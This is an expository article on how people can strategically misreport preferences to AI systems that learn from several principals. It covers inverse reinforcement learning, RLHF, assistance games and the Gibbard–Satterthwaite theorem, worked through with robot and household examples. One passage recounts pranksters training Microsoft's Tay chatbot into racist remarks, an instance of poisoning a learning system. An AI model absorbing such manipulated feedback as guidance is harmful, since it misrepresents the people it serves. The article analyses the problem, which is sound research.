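# Strategic misreporting of preferences to AI systems that learn from many people

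## How machines learn preferences from people

Strategic misreporting of preferences means misleading an AI system about what one wants in order to get a better outcome for oneself. It becomes possible when a system learns the preferences of several people, called its *principals*, from their behaviour, ratings or statements, and then acts for all of them together. Principals who know that the system is learning from them can influence what it learns. When they want different things, some of them can gain by exaggerating their preferences or acting out ones they do not have. Voters face a similar temptation when voting sincerely would waste their vote.

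### Rewards, behaviour and the way back

A robot might have to cross a room to a door, with a rug three squares wide and three deep in its way. The *state* is the floor square the robot is on, and its *actions* are single steps in the four compass directions. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every state. Following a policy from the starting square produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions. A *reward function* assigns each state or action a number for how much a person values it, and the reward of a trajectory is the sum of these numbers.

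Suppose the owner of the room values reaching the door at 10, each rug square at −2 and each step at −0.5. The straight path takes four steps and crosses three rug squares, so it earns 10 − 6 − 2 = 2. The path around the rug takes eight steps and earns 10 − 4 = 6. Given these numbers, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm will find the detour.

Choosing the numbers in a reward function is often the hard part. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and much else. Both were competent drivers, but they did not trust themselves to write down the weights. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from behaviour, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) assumed to be optimal when they posed the problem in *Algorithms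 for inverse reinforcement learning*. A learner that sees the owner walk around the rug can conclude that the owner dislikes crossing three rug squares at least as much as taking four extra steps. It cannot conclude much more, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere and makes every path optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added rules of thumb for picking one.

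Most methods narrow the search by assuming that reward is a weighted sum of known *features*. In the room, the features are reaching the door, rug squares and steps. A trajectory's *feature counts* are its totals for each feature, which are (1, 3, 4) for the straight path and (1, 0, 8) for the detour. Reward is the sum of these counts multiplied by their weights, so two policies with the same expected counts earn the same expected reward whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm therefore searches for a policy whose expected counts are close to the expert's, which guarantees performance close to the expert's even if the algorithm never recovers the true weights. Such a learner uses only the feature counts of a demonstration.

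People do not always take the best path, and a learner that assumed they did would find some behaviour inexplicable. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore modelled the demonstrator as *noisily optimal*: the probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its reward. A common version includes a rationality parameter β:

P(trajectory) = e^(β × reward of trajectory) / (the same expression summed over all possible trajectories)

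If the detour and the straight path were the only options, with rewards of 6 and 2, the owner would choose the detour about 98% of the time at β = 1, 73% at β = 0.25, and half the time at β = 0, where the choice is unrelated to the rewards. The learner picks the weights that make the observed trajectories most probable. With those weights, the model's expected feature counts equal the average counts in the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, describing each road segment by its type, speed, lanes and turns. Their predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the routes that drivers took, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers prefer the fastest road.

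### Learning from comparisons

A person may recognise good behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. For example, few people can steer a simulated robot with many joints through a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked contractors to watch pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and say which they preferred. A neural network learned a reward function from their answers while the agent trained to maximise that reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach the agent the backflip.

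The link between rewards and answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two items, a person prefers A with probability

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Chess ratings work in much the same way. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Only the gaps between rewards matter, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the predictions.

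Developers of large language models use the same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers written by people. They then ask *labelers* to compare answers, fit a reward function to those comparisons, and train the model to score highly on it, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's behavior after the first stage. Liu, Shi and Sun reproduce one comparison in which a person asked two models who the president of South Africa was. The person preferred the answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source to the one that said "Jacob Zuma". Developers fit the reward function to very many such choices, usually made by many people.

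*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that one model covers learning from both comparisons and demonstrations. A labeler chooses between two options, while a demonstrator implicitly chooses from every trajectory he or she could have produced. In each case, the learner assumes that people are exponentially more likely to choose better options and infers the reward from their choices. The model has a parameter for how reliably people choose what they want, but none for what they hope the machine will do with their answer.

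### The assistance game

Plain inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the robot only watches and that the human behaves like an expert working alone, without regard to the robot's need to learn, as Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) explain in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) had already dropped both assumptions in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is now usually called an *assistance game*.

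A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game has two players, a human and a robot. It is defined by a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions, a set of possible preference parameters θ, and a reward function that depends on the state, the two actions and θ. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. Both players know the initial probability of each θ, but only the human observes the actual one. Both see the state and each other's actions. At every step, both players receive the same reward, which is the human's.

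In the paper's worked example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values *p* paperclips and *q* staples at θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the human puts on paperclips. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Before the human moves, the robot treats every value of θ as equally likely.

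A human with θ = 0.49 likes staples slightly more than paperclips. An expert working alone would make two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, rather than the mixed pair, worth 1. But a robot that expects an expert will take two staples as evidence that θ is between 0 and 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot then does best to act on the average of its belief, here 0.25. At θ = 0.25, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and the mixed batch 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to the human.

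If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ is 0.5, the only value at which an expert would have no reason to prefer two of a kind. The robot then makes 50 of each, which the human values at 50.

| Human's choice (θ = 0.49) | Value now | Robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
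| 1 of each | 1 | 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.02 at once and gains 4.1 later. By the same arithmetic, the mixed pair does at least as well as two staples when 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), which means θ is at least 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it does at least as well as two paperclips when θ is at most 51/92, or about 0.554. An expert working alone would make the mixed pair only when θ is exactly 0.5.

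The human's departure from what the robot expects is benign here. The robot ends up with a false estimate, 0.5 instead of 0.49, but the "expert" choice would have left it at 0.25. The robot also makes the same batch it would have made if it had known θ exactly. This is *teaching*, and it also works outside the toy case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person steering a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, while the robot ran Ziebart's method. Demonstrations computed to teach left the robot with a clearly better policy than expert demonstrations did. The expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, while the teacher also visited the other good spot so that the robot learned about both.

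A robot that cannot recognise teaching may be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) introduces a block-building game in which the human wants one of two shapes. At one point, the only good move towards the first shape is to place a block at the side, while side and top are equally good for the second. Let *b* be the robot's initial probability that the human wants the first shape. If the robot sees a side placement and assumes the human is an expert working alone, its new probability is at most 2b/(1 + b). Starting from 0.25, the probability rises to at most 0.4, so the robot still builds the second shape, and the human has no move that will stop it. A robot that interprets moves as teaching avoids this problem because it reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have signalled this by placing the block on top.

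### Why one principal has no motive to deceive

A robot that knows θ chooses the action with the highest reward for the human, which is the action the human would have chosen for it. A false belief can at best lead to the same action and may lead to a worse one. If θ is 0.3, an informed robot makes 90 staples, worth 63 to the human. If the human persuaded it that θ was 0.5, it would make the mixed batch, worth 50. This argument assumes that the robot acts well on what it learns. With a badly built robot, a user might get better service by overstating a preference, but this would still serve the payoff that both players share.

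The shared payoff leaves other difficulties, though the two described here give the human no reason to lie. The first is that the human and the assistant must learn to interpret each other's signals. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this problem in repeated play in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. Their efficient algorithms achieve about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward of the best joint policy, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round over time. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The second difficulty is the number of possible preferences. Earlier experiments used around ten reward parameters or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with roughly 10^400 possible preferences.

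### A second principal

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the single human with several. The robot maximises *social welfare*, a combined measure of everyone's reward, usually the sum. Each human still cares about their own reward, so the game is "no longer fully cooperative".

The office supplies example shows how the argument for honesty fails. Suppose Ann has θ = 0.3 and Ben has θ = 0.7. For simplicity, each states a value of θ to a robot that treats both values as true and maximises the sum of their rewards. The robot will make 90 staples if the average of the two stated values is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each if it is in between.

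| Ann states | Ben states | Robot makes | Ann's reward | Ben's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (true) | 0.7 (true) | 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 (true) | 90 staples | 63 | 27 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Ann gains 13 by stating 0.1, but Ben loses 23, so together they lose 10. The robot optimises correctly, but it maximises the sum of Ann's and Ben's rewards, and the action that does this may not be the one that maximises Ann's. When Ann was the only person, the same action did both, which was her only reason to be honest.

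Ben can misreport too. If he states 0.9, the robot goes back to 50 of each, and neither person can then do better by changing only their own statement. The outcome is the same as if both had been honest, but the robot now has false estimates of both people's preferences, which will mislead it in any later task with different quantities. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from voting theory, implies that nearly every rule for combining unrestricted preferences, not just adding up rewards, gives someone a chance to gain by misreporting.

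### What does not count as misreporting

Plenty of human feedback is wrong without being strategic. Christiano and colleagues assumed that their contractors answered at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any answer at 95%, even when one option is clearly better. Random mistakes like these are called *error*. They fall on both sides, so more data dilutes them. Ann's statement, by contrast, leans the same way every time, so asking her again will not help.

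*Irrationality* is more troublesome for the learner because it can also bias choices in one direction. Someone may take a worse route every day out of habit. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the noisily optimal model cannot explain people's behavior when their reward is known, it cannot infer an unknown reward from their behavior. People may also be ignorant of their own tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person whose estimate of their own reward approaches the truth over time, so their early choices are less reliable evidence than later ones. Neither of these people is trying to influence the machine, and both would behave the same way if it stopped observing them. Ann and a teacher would both behave differently, but the teacher's demonstration makes the machine's estimate more accurate, while Ann's statement makes it less accurate.

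*Sabotage* comes from people whom the machine is not supposed to serve, though it is not always clear who those people are. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned to converse from the messages Twitter users sent it, and within a day pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in the later of two papers titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, treat the pranksters as users who wanted offensive entertainment and sent extreme examples to shift the bot's behaviour towards it. On that reading they were principals who exaggerated, as Ann did. If Microsoft never meant to serve such wishes, they were attackers, and the remedy is to keep them out. Excluding Ann would not be a remedy, because her reward is part of what the robot is supposed to maximise.

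## Whether early value-learning research assumed honest people

People have a motive to misreport their preferences to a machine only when it also serves someone else, and research on value learning took about twenty years to reach that case. When Fickinger and colleagues took it up in July 2020, they wrote that existing algorithms relied on demonstrations being "truly representative of the human's preferences". That is a fair description, but earlier researchers had made the assumption for different reasons. Inverse reinforcement learning excluded dishonesty because its demonstrators did not react to the machine. The assistance game had only one human, who wanted the robot to learn their true preferences. Most early work with several people took their preferences as given.

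### Demonstrators who ignore the machine

The learner in Ng and Russell's original problem is like a naturalist watching an animal forage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later gave the name "demonstration by expert" to the assumption that the human acts as if there were no robot. They found it in Ng and Russell's paper, in Abbeel and Ng's paper and, with some noise added, in Ziebart's method.

Assuming that a person acts as an expert in isolation is stronger than assuming that they are honest. An honest person might slow down or take a detour to help a robot learn, but an expert in isolation would not. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Dylan Hadfield-Menell said that inverse reinforcement learning treats behaviour as produced "without the person knowing that the robot is watching them". He gave the example of a morning routine of getting up, washing and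 fetching coffee. He thought most people would do this differently if they knew that their new robot was learning from it.

Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on where the data come from. Ziebart's taxi drivers presumably chose their routes to get somewhere, not to influence a researcher who might later analyse the records. The assumption becomes less reasonable when people learn that a machine will act on what they do, and that its actions will affect them. Early experiments rarely created that situation, because the learner's task was usually to drive or navigate as the expert had, and the expert had little stake in the result.

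### Honesty as a consequence of shared rewards

By 2016, researchers had begun to model demonstrators who respond to the machine, but only to help it. In "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning," Hadfield-Menell and colleagues told designers to expect users to violate the assumption that demonstrators act as experts, because users would be trying to teach the machine. They did not need to assume honesty separately, because the human and the machine shared a reward, which gave the human a reason to teach and none to deceive.

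Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrasted this with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer must design incentives for an employee with his own desires. They argued that a robot has no desires of its own, so misalignment in AI comes entirely from the robot's lack of information about what the human wants. With two humans, the incentive problem returns on the human side, because the robot gets its information from people whose interests conflict.

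The 2016 paper came close to saying this. Its survey of related work mentions attempts to infer players' payoffs in games where the players have different goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that it would be interesting to extend their own model in a similar way, "akin to mechanism design", to a robot that maximises the collective utility of humans who "may have competing objectives". Mechanism design is the branch of economics that sets the rules of a game so that self-interested players bring about a desired result. One of its central problems is getting people to reveal private information truthfully, so anyone who followed up the suggestion would have run into misreporting almost at once. But the suggestion is a single sentence and does not mention dishonesty.

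Hadfield-Menell distinguished the one-human game from the game people actually face, which he told Filan has "multiple people, non-stationary rewards, partial information". He also said that people adapt their behaviour to what a system will eventually do, and he thought that the incentive to adapt drives much of alignment. In a game with one human it does, because the human adapts by teaching the system, but Ann's exaggeration is also an adaptation to what the system will do.

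### Several people taken at their word

Researchers started with a single human partly because that problem was hard enough. Critch and Russell (2017) made this point in *Servant of Many Masters* about aligning a machine with one person, or with a team in close agreement, before they turned to principals who disagree. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that when people share the same beliefs, an agent acting for all of them should maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell asked what happens when people's factual beliefs differ.

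In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob have a robot to divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement, which is effectively a bet. Critch and Russell prove that no robot maximising a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can implement it. To serve both people efficiently, judged by each person's own beliefs, the robot has to shift weight towards whoever predicted its observations better.

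In the example, the robot knows what Alice and Bob believe. Suppose instead that it has to ask them, takes their answers as true and starts with equal weights. When it sees the cake, it multiplies each person's utility by the probability that person gave to its colour. If both are honest and the cake is green, giving it all to Bob scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and splitting it scores 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, so Bob gets the cake. But if Alice says she is only 50% sure of red, she still gets all of a red cake, and the robot now splits a green one because splitting scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 28.

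| Alice's stated chance of red | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (true) | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 50% | All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |

When Alice hides her confidence, she gains 2 and Bob loses 9, judged by each person's real beliefs. She keeps her winnings from the bet but no longer pays in full when she loses.

Critch and Russell's assumptions rule out misstating beliefs. Their principals have "common knowledge of one another's current beliefs" when they create the robot, meaning that each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows it, and so on. A principal cannot misstate a belief that everyone already knows. Critch and Russell call the assumption critical, and in a footnote they ask future researchers to help principals reach such knowledge or to find a way to do without it. They also suggest extending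 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's bargaining theory, which deals with parties who hold private information. They were therefore aware of this limitation, though they did not describe it as a problem of lying.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a way for machines to make moral decisions by combining many people's judgements. It builds on proposals by Greene and colleagues and by Conitzer and colleagues to use voting theory for this purpose. The data are 18,254,285 choices made by 1,303,778 people on Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors to choose between two outcomes of an accident with a driverless car. The system fits a model of each person's preferences to their choices and merges the models into one. When a car faces a dilemma, the system uses the merged model to predict how people would rank the options,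 then applies a voting rule to those rankings.

Like the Bradley–Terry model, this model allows for noise in people's choices. Noothigattu and colleagues quote Conitzer's argument that combining many people's views will cancel out "idiosyncratic moral mistakes". Combining views would not cancel out exaggeration by people who share an interest.

Voting rules differ in how easily voters can manipulate them, but in this system a model casts the votes. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the common voting rules all pick the same winner, the option with the highest typical value in the merged model. Anyone who wanted to influence the car would therefore have to do it when answering the questions. Few visitors had a reason to try, because the website was built to study how people judge such cases, and the idea of automating decisions with the answers came later. The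 answers may well be sincere for that reason. A carmaker that announced in advance that its cars would follow the next million answers could be less confident that those answers were sincere, although a single respondent would have very little influence.

The same goes for a parallel study of kidney exchange by Freedman and colleagues, which Noothigattu and colleagues describe. The researchers asked 289 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare eight simplified types of patient. They used the answers to break ties between plans that would match the same number of patients with donors. The workers were paid outsiders. Patients, or hospitals answering for their own patients, would have had much more to gain from influencing the weight given to each type.

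Research on demonstrations by several people avoided conflict among them in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that Natarajan and colleagues (2010) had a learner watch several actors cooperating to maximise a common reward. In the December 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues describe two later studies. Castro and colleagues (2019) learned from demonstrators whose skill levels differed but were known. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2020) learned from "like-minded teachers", each of whom acts optimally for a random variation on the same underlying reward, and showed that a learner which matches feature counts then finds a good policy. Fickinger and colleagues note that none of this work considers demonstrators who act strategically.

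### Russell's lists of problems with many humans

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the papers that introduced inverse reinforcement learning and the assistance game, has several times listed the difficulties of serving many people. His longest discussion is in *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019), a book for general readers, and deceiving the robot is not among the problems he discusses there. He begins with a robot that is loyal only to its owner, Harriet. When her anniversary dinner clashes with a meeting, the robot delays the plane of the person she is due to meet. A robot that cares equally about everyone would leave Harriet without dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently, so nobody would buy it. Russell calls this the Somalia problem. He then discusses people with different beliefs, the difficulty of comparing one person's happiness with another's, choices that affect how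 many people will exist, and preferences based on envy or malice.

Russell comes close to considering misreporting when he discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a person who feels pleasure and pain so much more intensely than others that a robot maximising total happiness would give him nearly everything. Russell writes that such a person "could assert" that any extra resources would do more good in his hands. He takes the assertion to be true and asks whether its consequences are acceptable. But somebody with ordinary feelings could assert the same thing, and another of Russell's examples shows how hard it would be to refute. Alice may value a pinprick at −1 and a lollipop at +1, or at −1000 and +1000. Either way, she will give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick, so her choices between them do not reveal which scale is hers.

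Russell is fairly optimistic that machines can learn people's preference scales by observing them over time, perhaps with help from neuroscience. That seems plausible for people who do not know what the observations are for. If they learn that reacting more strongly gets them a larger share, the observations become less informative.

Russell's model of kindness gives people a motive to misreport that he does not mention. In the model, a person's utility is their own well-being plus a "caring factor" times the other person's well-being. If Alice is selfish and Bob is kind, Russell says, a robot maximising the sum of their utilities will typically leave Bob with less well-being than Alice, but Bob will be at peace with this and would resist any transfer from Alice to himself.

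A small calculation suggests that, under this rule, even a person who cares about others can do better by hiding it. Suppose that the robot has 100 units to divide, that well-being is the square root of the units a person receives, and that Bob cares about Alice's well-being as much as his own. The robot then counts Alice's well-being twice, once on her account and once on Bob's. It gives her 80 units and Bob 20, which makes Bob's utility √20 + √80, or about 13.4. Bob would prefer an equal division, worth 2 × √50, or about 14.1, and he can get it by pretending not to care about Alice. The lie raises his utility by about 0.7 and lowers hers by about 1.9.

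Russell's *Provably Beneficial AI* slides from the same year include one headed "One robot, many humans", which lists Harsanyi's weighted sum, the shifting weights for people with different beliefs, utility monsters and the Somalia problem. On the next slide, Russell proposes giving no weight to sadism, pride and envy. Neither slide mentions lying, although the proposal would give a sadist a good reason to disguise his wishes. Russell admits in the book that it is hard to tell a person who cares a lot about others but is envious from one who cares only a little and has no envy.

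Russell co-wrote both 2020 papers on multi-principal assistance games, but neither of two later essays he wrote raises the possibility that people will misrepresent what they want. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) cites the December paper as an example of an assistance game with several humans. He later asks how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person, and he names three issues: the preferences of evil individuals, goods that people value because they confer standing relative to others, and the comparison of preferences between people. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he cites the same paper and lists the same issues.

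The omission is only limited evidence, because both lists begin with "issues include" and the second essay says there are too many open problems to name them all. Russell may have left misreporting out for lack of space. Still, his lists changed little after he co-wrote two papers on misreporting, and they were still about how to weigh people's preferences once the machine knows them.

### Earlier work on self-interested data

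Researchers in statistics and machine learning had studied strategic misreporting well before 2020, in a different setting. Perote and Perote-Peña (2004), in *Strategy-proof Estimators for Simple Regression*, considered how to fit a line to data when the people who supply the data care where the line goes. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2008), in *Incentive Compatible Regression Learning*, studied a more general version in which each person has a view of the correct values, wants the learned function to agree with it, and may report false values to make it do so.

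In the simplest case, the system has to choose a single number. Suppose three people share an office and want it at 18, 20 and 25 degrees. If the thermostat is set to minimise the squared distance from their stated wishes, the result is the average, 21. If the third person asks for 37 instead, the average becomes 25, the temperature that person wants. Ordinary least-squares regression can be manipulated in the same way. Dekel and colleagues identified conditions under which nobody gains by lying if the data are fitted in other ways, and showed that payments can help where those conditions fail.

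Before 2020, researchers had already considered that people might lie to a learning algorithm, and their community overlapped with the one studying value learning. Ariel Procaccia worked on strategic regression, on the voting system for driverless cars and on learning from like-minded teachers. Yet the December 2020 paper cites neither of the regression papers. The settings differ in an important way, because people in regression state values directly and can state a false number as easily as a true one. A demonstrator has to act out the lie, so the environment limits which lies are possible, and some are unpleasant to carry out.

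Some proposals do not rely on people's reports in this way. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a machine should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. A false statement would then help the person who made it only if it distorted the machine's estimate of those wants.

In the research that descends from Ng and Russell, the July 2020 paper appears to be the first to deal explicitly with people misrepresenting their preferences to a machine that serves several of them. Fickinger and colleagues presented it at a workshop on incentives in machine learning. Its authors included Hadfield-Menell and Russell, who had made their remark about mechanism design four years earlier. The December paper, for a workshop on cooperative AI, added Andrew Critch as an author and listed the problem of learning from "multiple strategic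 demonstrators" as one of its contributions. The main impossibility result in both papers comes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who proved it in the 1970s for voting and similar procedures.

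## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and machines that serve many people

Ann and Ben share a household robot with one free afternoon, which it can spend on the garden, the kitchen or the workshop. Ann values these jobs at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Each of them reports a value for each job to the robot, and each person's values must add up to 1 so that nobody can win just by naming enormous ones. The robot does the job with the largest total. Fickinger and colleagues use the same values to show that the best choice for a group may be nobody's favourite.

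If both are honest, the totals are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, so the robot cleans the kitchen, which is worth 0.4 to each. If Ann instead claims (1, 0, 0), the totals become 1, 0.4 and 0.6. The robot does the garden, Ann gets 0.6 and Ben gets nothing. Ben can do the same with the workshop. If both exaggerate, the garden and the workshop tie, the robot flips a coin, and each gets 0.3 on average.

| Ann's reward, Ben's reward | Ben is honest | Ben claims (0, 0, 1) |
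|---|---|---|
| Ann is honest | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.6 |
| Ann claims (1, 0, 0) | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Exaggerating earns Ann 0.2 more if Ben is honest and 0.3 more if he is not, and the same holds for Ben, but when both exaggerate, each gets less than if both had been honest. When they exaggerated about office supplies, their lies cancelled out and the robot still made the right batch, but here the lies prevent the compromise. Making the numbers add up to 1 does not help, because Ann lies about proportions by moving weight from the kitchen to the garden.

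Claiming (1, 0, 0) is Ann's best move whatever Ben states. It makes the garden the sole winner unless Ben puts all his weight on one other job, in which case the best she can get is a tie. A choice that is at least as good as any other, whatever everyone else does, is a *dominant strategy*. Both people have a dominant strategy under the robot's rule, so the rule is *straightforward* in Gibbard's terminology. It is not *strategyproof*, because that would require honest reporting to be the dominant strategy.

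### The theorem and a short proof

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in a 1975 paper, independently proved that no rule in a very wide class can both find the compromise and reward honesty. Their theorem covers any rule that picks a single outcome from people's rankings without using chance, provided that people may hold any ranking and at least three outcomes can win. If such a rule is strategyproof, it has a dictator, one fixed person whose favourite among the possible outcomes always wins.

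Conitzer and Walsh state the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a survey of research on strategic voting. If there are three or more options and voters may rank them in any order, every deterministic rule for choosing one winner has a dictator, has an option that can never win, or sometimes gives a voter a reason to lie.

The proof is short for two people and three jobs. Suppose a strategyproof rule chooses the garden, and Ben then changes his ranking without moving any job from below the garden to above it. The garden must still win. If the kitchen, for example, won instead, Ben could gain by misreporting. If his old ranking put the kitchen above the garden, he could have gained by submitting the new one. Otherwise, both rankings put the garden above the kitchen, and if the new ranking were his true one, he could gain by submitting the old one.

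It follows that a job everyone ranks first must win, because some set of rankings makes it win and moving it to the top of each ranking cannot change that. It also follows that a job cannot win if everyone prefers the same other job to it. If it did, everyone could move the preferred job to first place and the original winner to second, and the original winner would still win. This contradicts the first result, since everyone now ranks the preferred job first.

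Let Ann rank the jobs garden, kitchen, workshop, and let Ben rank them kitchen, garden, workshop. The workshop cannot win, because both prefer the kitchen to it. Suppose the garden wins. If Ben now submits kitchen, workshop, garden, the workshop still cannot win, for the same reason. The kitchen cannot win either, because Ben would then have gained by submitting this ranking in the first place. So the garden wins even when Ben ranks it last, and no other ranking he submits can change that. It therefore wins whenever Ann ranks it first. If the kitchen had won at the start, the same reasoning would show that it wins whenever Ben ranks it first.

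The argument works for any two jobs, so either Ann can always secure the first or Ben can always secure the second. If Ann can secure the garden, Ben cannot secure the kitchen or the workshop, because they would sometimes demand different jobs and could not both get their way. Since Ben cannot secure the kitchen, Ann can secure the workshop, and since he cannot secure the workshop, she can secure the kitchen. Ann can therefore secure any of the three jobs, which makes her a dictator.

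The last step fails when there are only two jobs. For example, a rule can choose the garden unless both people prefer the kitchen, and neither can gain by lying. Majority voting between two options is also strategyproof.

### Behaviour as a kind of vote

Gibbard derived the result about voting from a more general one about *game forms*, which also applies to machines that do not ask for rankings, such as a robot that watches people clean or a chatbot trained on their ratings. A game form lists the actions open to each person and assigns an outcome to every combination of actions, but it leaves out the players' values. The actions could be ballots, sets of three numbers, walks around a rug or answers to a thousand comparisons. Any inference the machine makes from them is part of the rule that assigns the outcomes. Gibbard proved that if a game form does not involve chance and gives every player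 a dominant strategy whatever their preferences are, it has either a dictator or at most two possible outcomes.

The result about voting and the result about game forms are linked by a simple construction. Suppose that a learning robot did give everyone a dominant action for every ranking they might have. An engineer could then build a voting machine around it. People would submit rankings, and the machine would look up the dominant action for each ranking and feed these actions to the robot. Submitting an honest ranking would be dominant, because the machine would then do the best possible thing on that person's behalf. The voting machine would therefore have to be trivial, and so would the robot, at least when people play the dominant actions. Vlek, in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides on the 1973 paper, writes the construction as

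v(P₁, …, Pₙ) = g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ))

Here P₁ to Pₙ are the rankings, each σ translates a ranking into an action, g is the game form and v is the resulting voting scheme.

So a machine cannot avoid the theorem's limits by inferring preferences instead of asking for them. Inverse reinforcement learning changes what people must do to mislead the machine, and may make this harder, but people who know about the machine can still choose their behaviour to mislead it. The theorem does not apply to evidence that people cannot control, and it does not matter in practice if people do not know that a machine will use the evidence.

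### Adding chance

The 1973 theorem covers only rules that don't use chance, but Ann and Ben's robot flips a coin to break ties. Chance also seems to offer a way to measure how strongly people feel. With her values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, Ann would rather have the kitchen for certain, worth 0.4 to her, than an even chance of the garden or the workshop, worth 0.3 on average. If her values were 0.8, 0.2 and 0, she would prefer the gamble. She ranks the jobs in the same order in both cases, so only a choice involving chance can reveal the difference.

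Gibbard (1977) proved in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that when people submit rankings without ties, every strategyproof scheme, including those that use chance, is a lottery over schemes of two types. A *unilateral* scheme depends on one particular person's ballot, and a *duple* scheme can only choose between two fixed options. For example, adopting the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot is a lottery over unilateral schemes, and holding a majority vote between two randomly drawn options is a lottery over duple schemes.

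Drawing a ballot from the hat gives Ann and Ben 0.3 each on average. Drawing two jobs gives them slightly more. They disagree about every pair, so if a coin settles ties, the robot does each job a third of the time and each of them gets 0.33. But this scheme will sometimes leave out a job that both rank first. Gibbard called both types of lottery "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide.

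A designer might at least require that the robot never do one job when everyone prefers another. Gibbard showed, in a corollary he credited to Hugo Sonnenschein, that with three or more options this requirement leaves only *random dictatorship*, in which each person has a fixed probability of getting their first choice. Random dictatorship is fair if the probabilities are equal, but it misses compromises. Ann and Ben would both prefer a clean kitchen, worth 0.4, to the coin flip. Gibbard also proved that only an ordinary dictatorship remains if the designer rules out any lottery when everyone would prefer another one.

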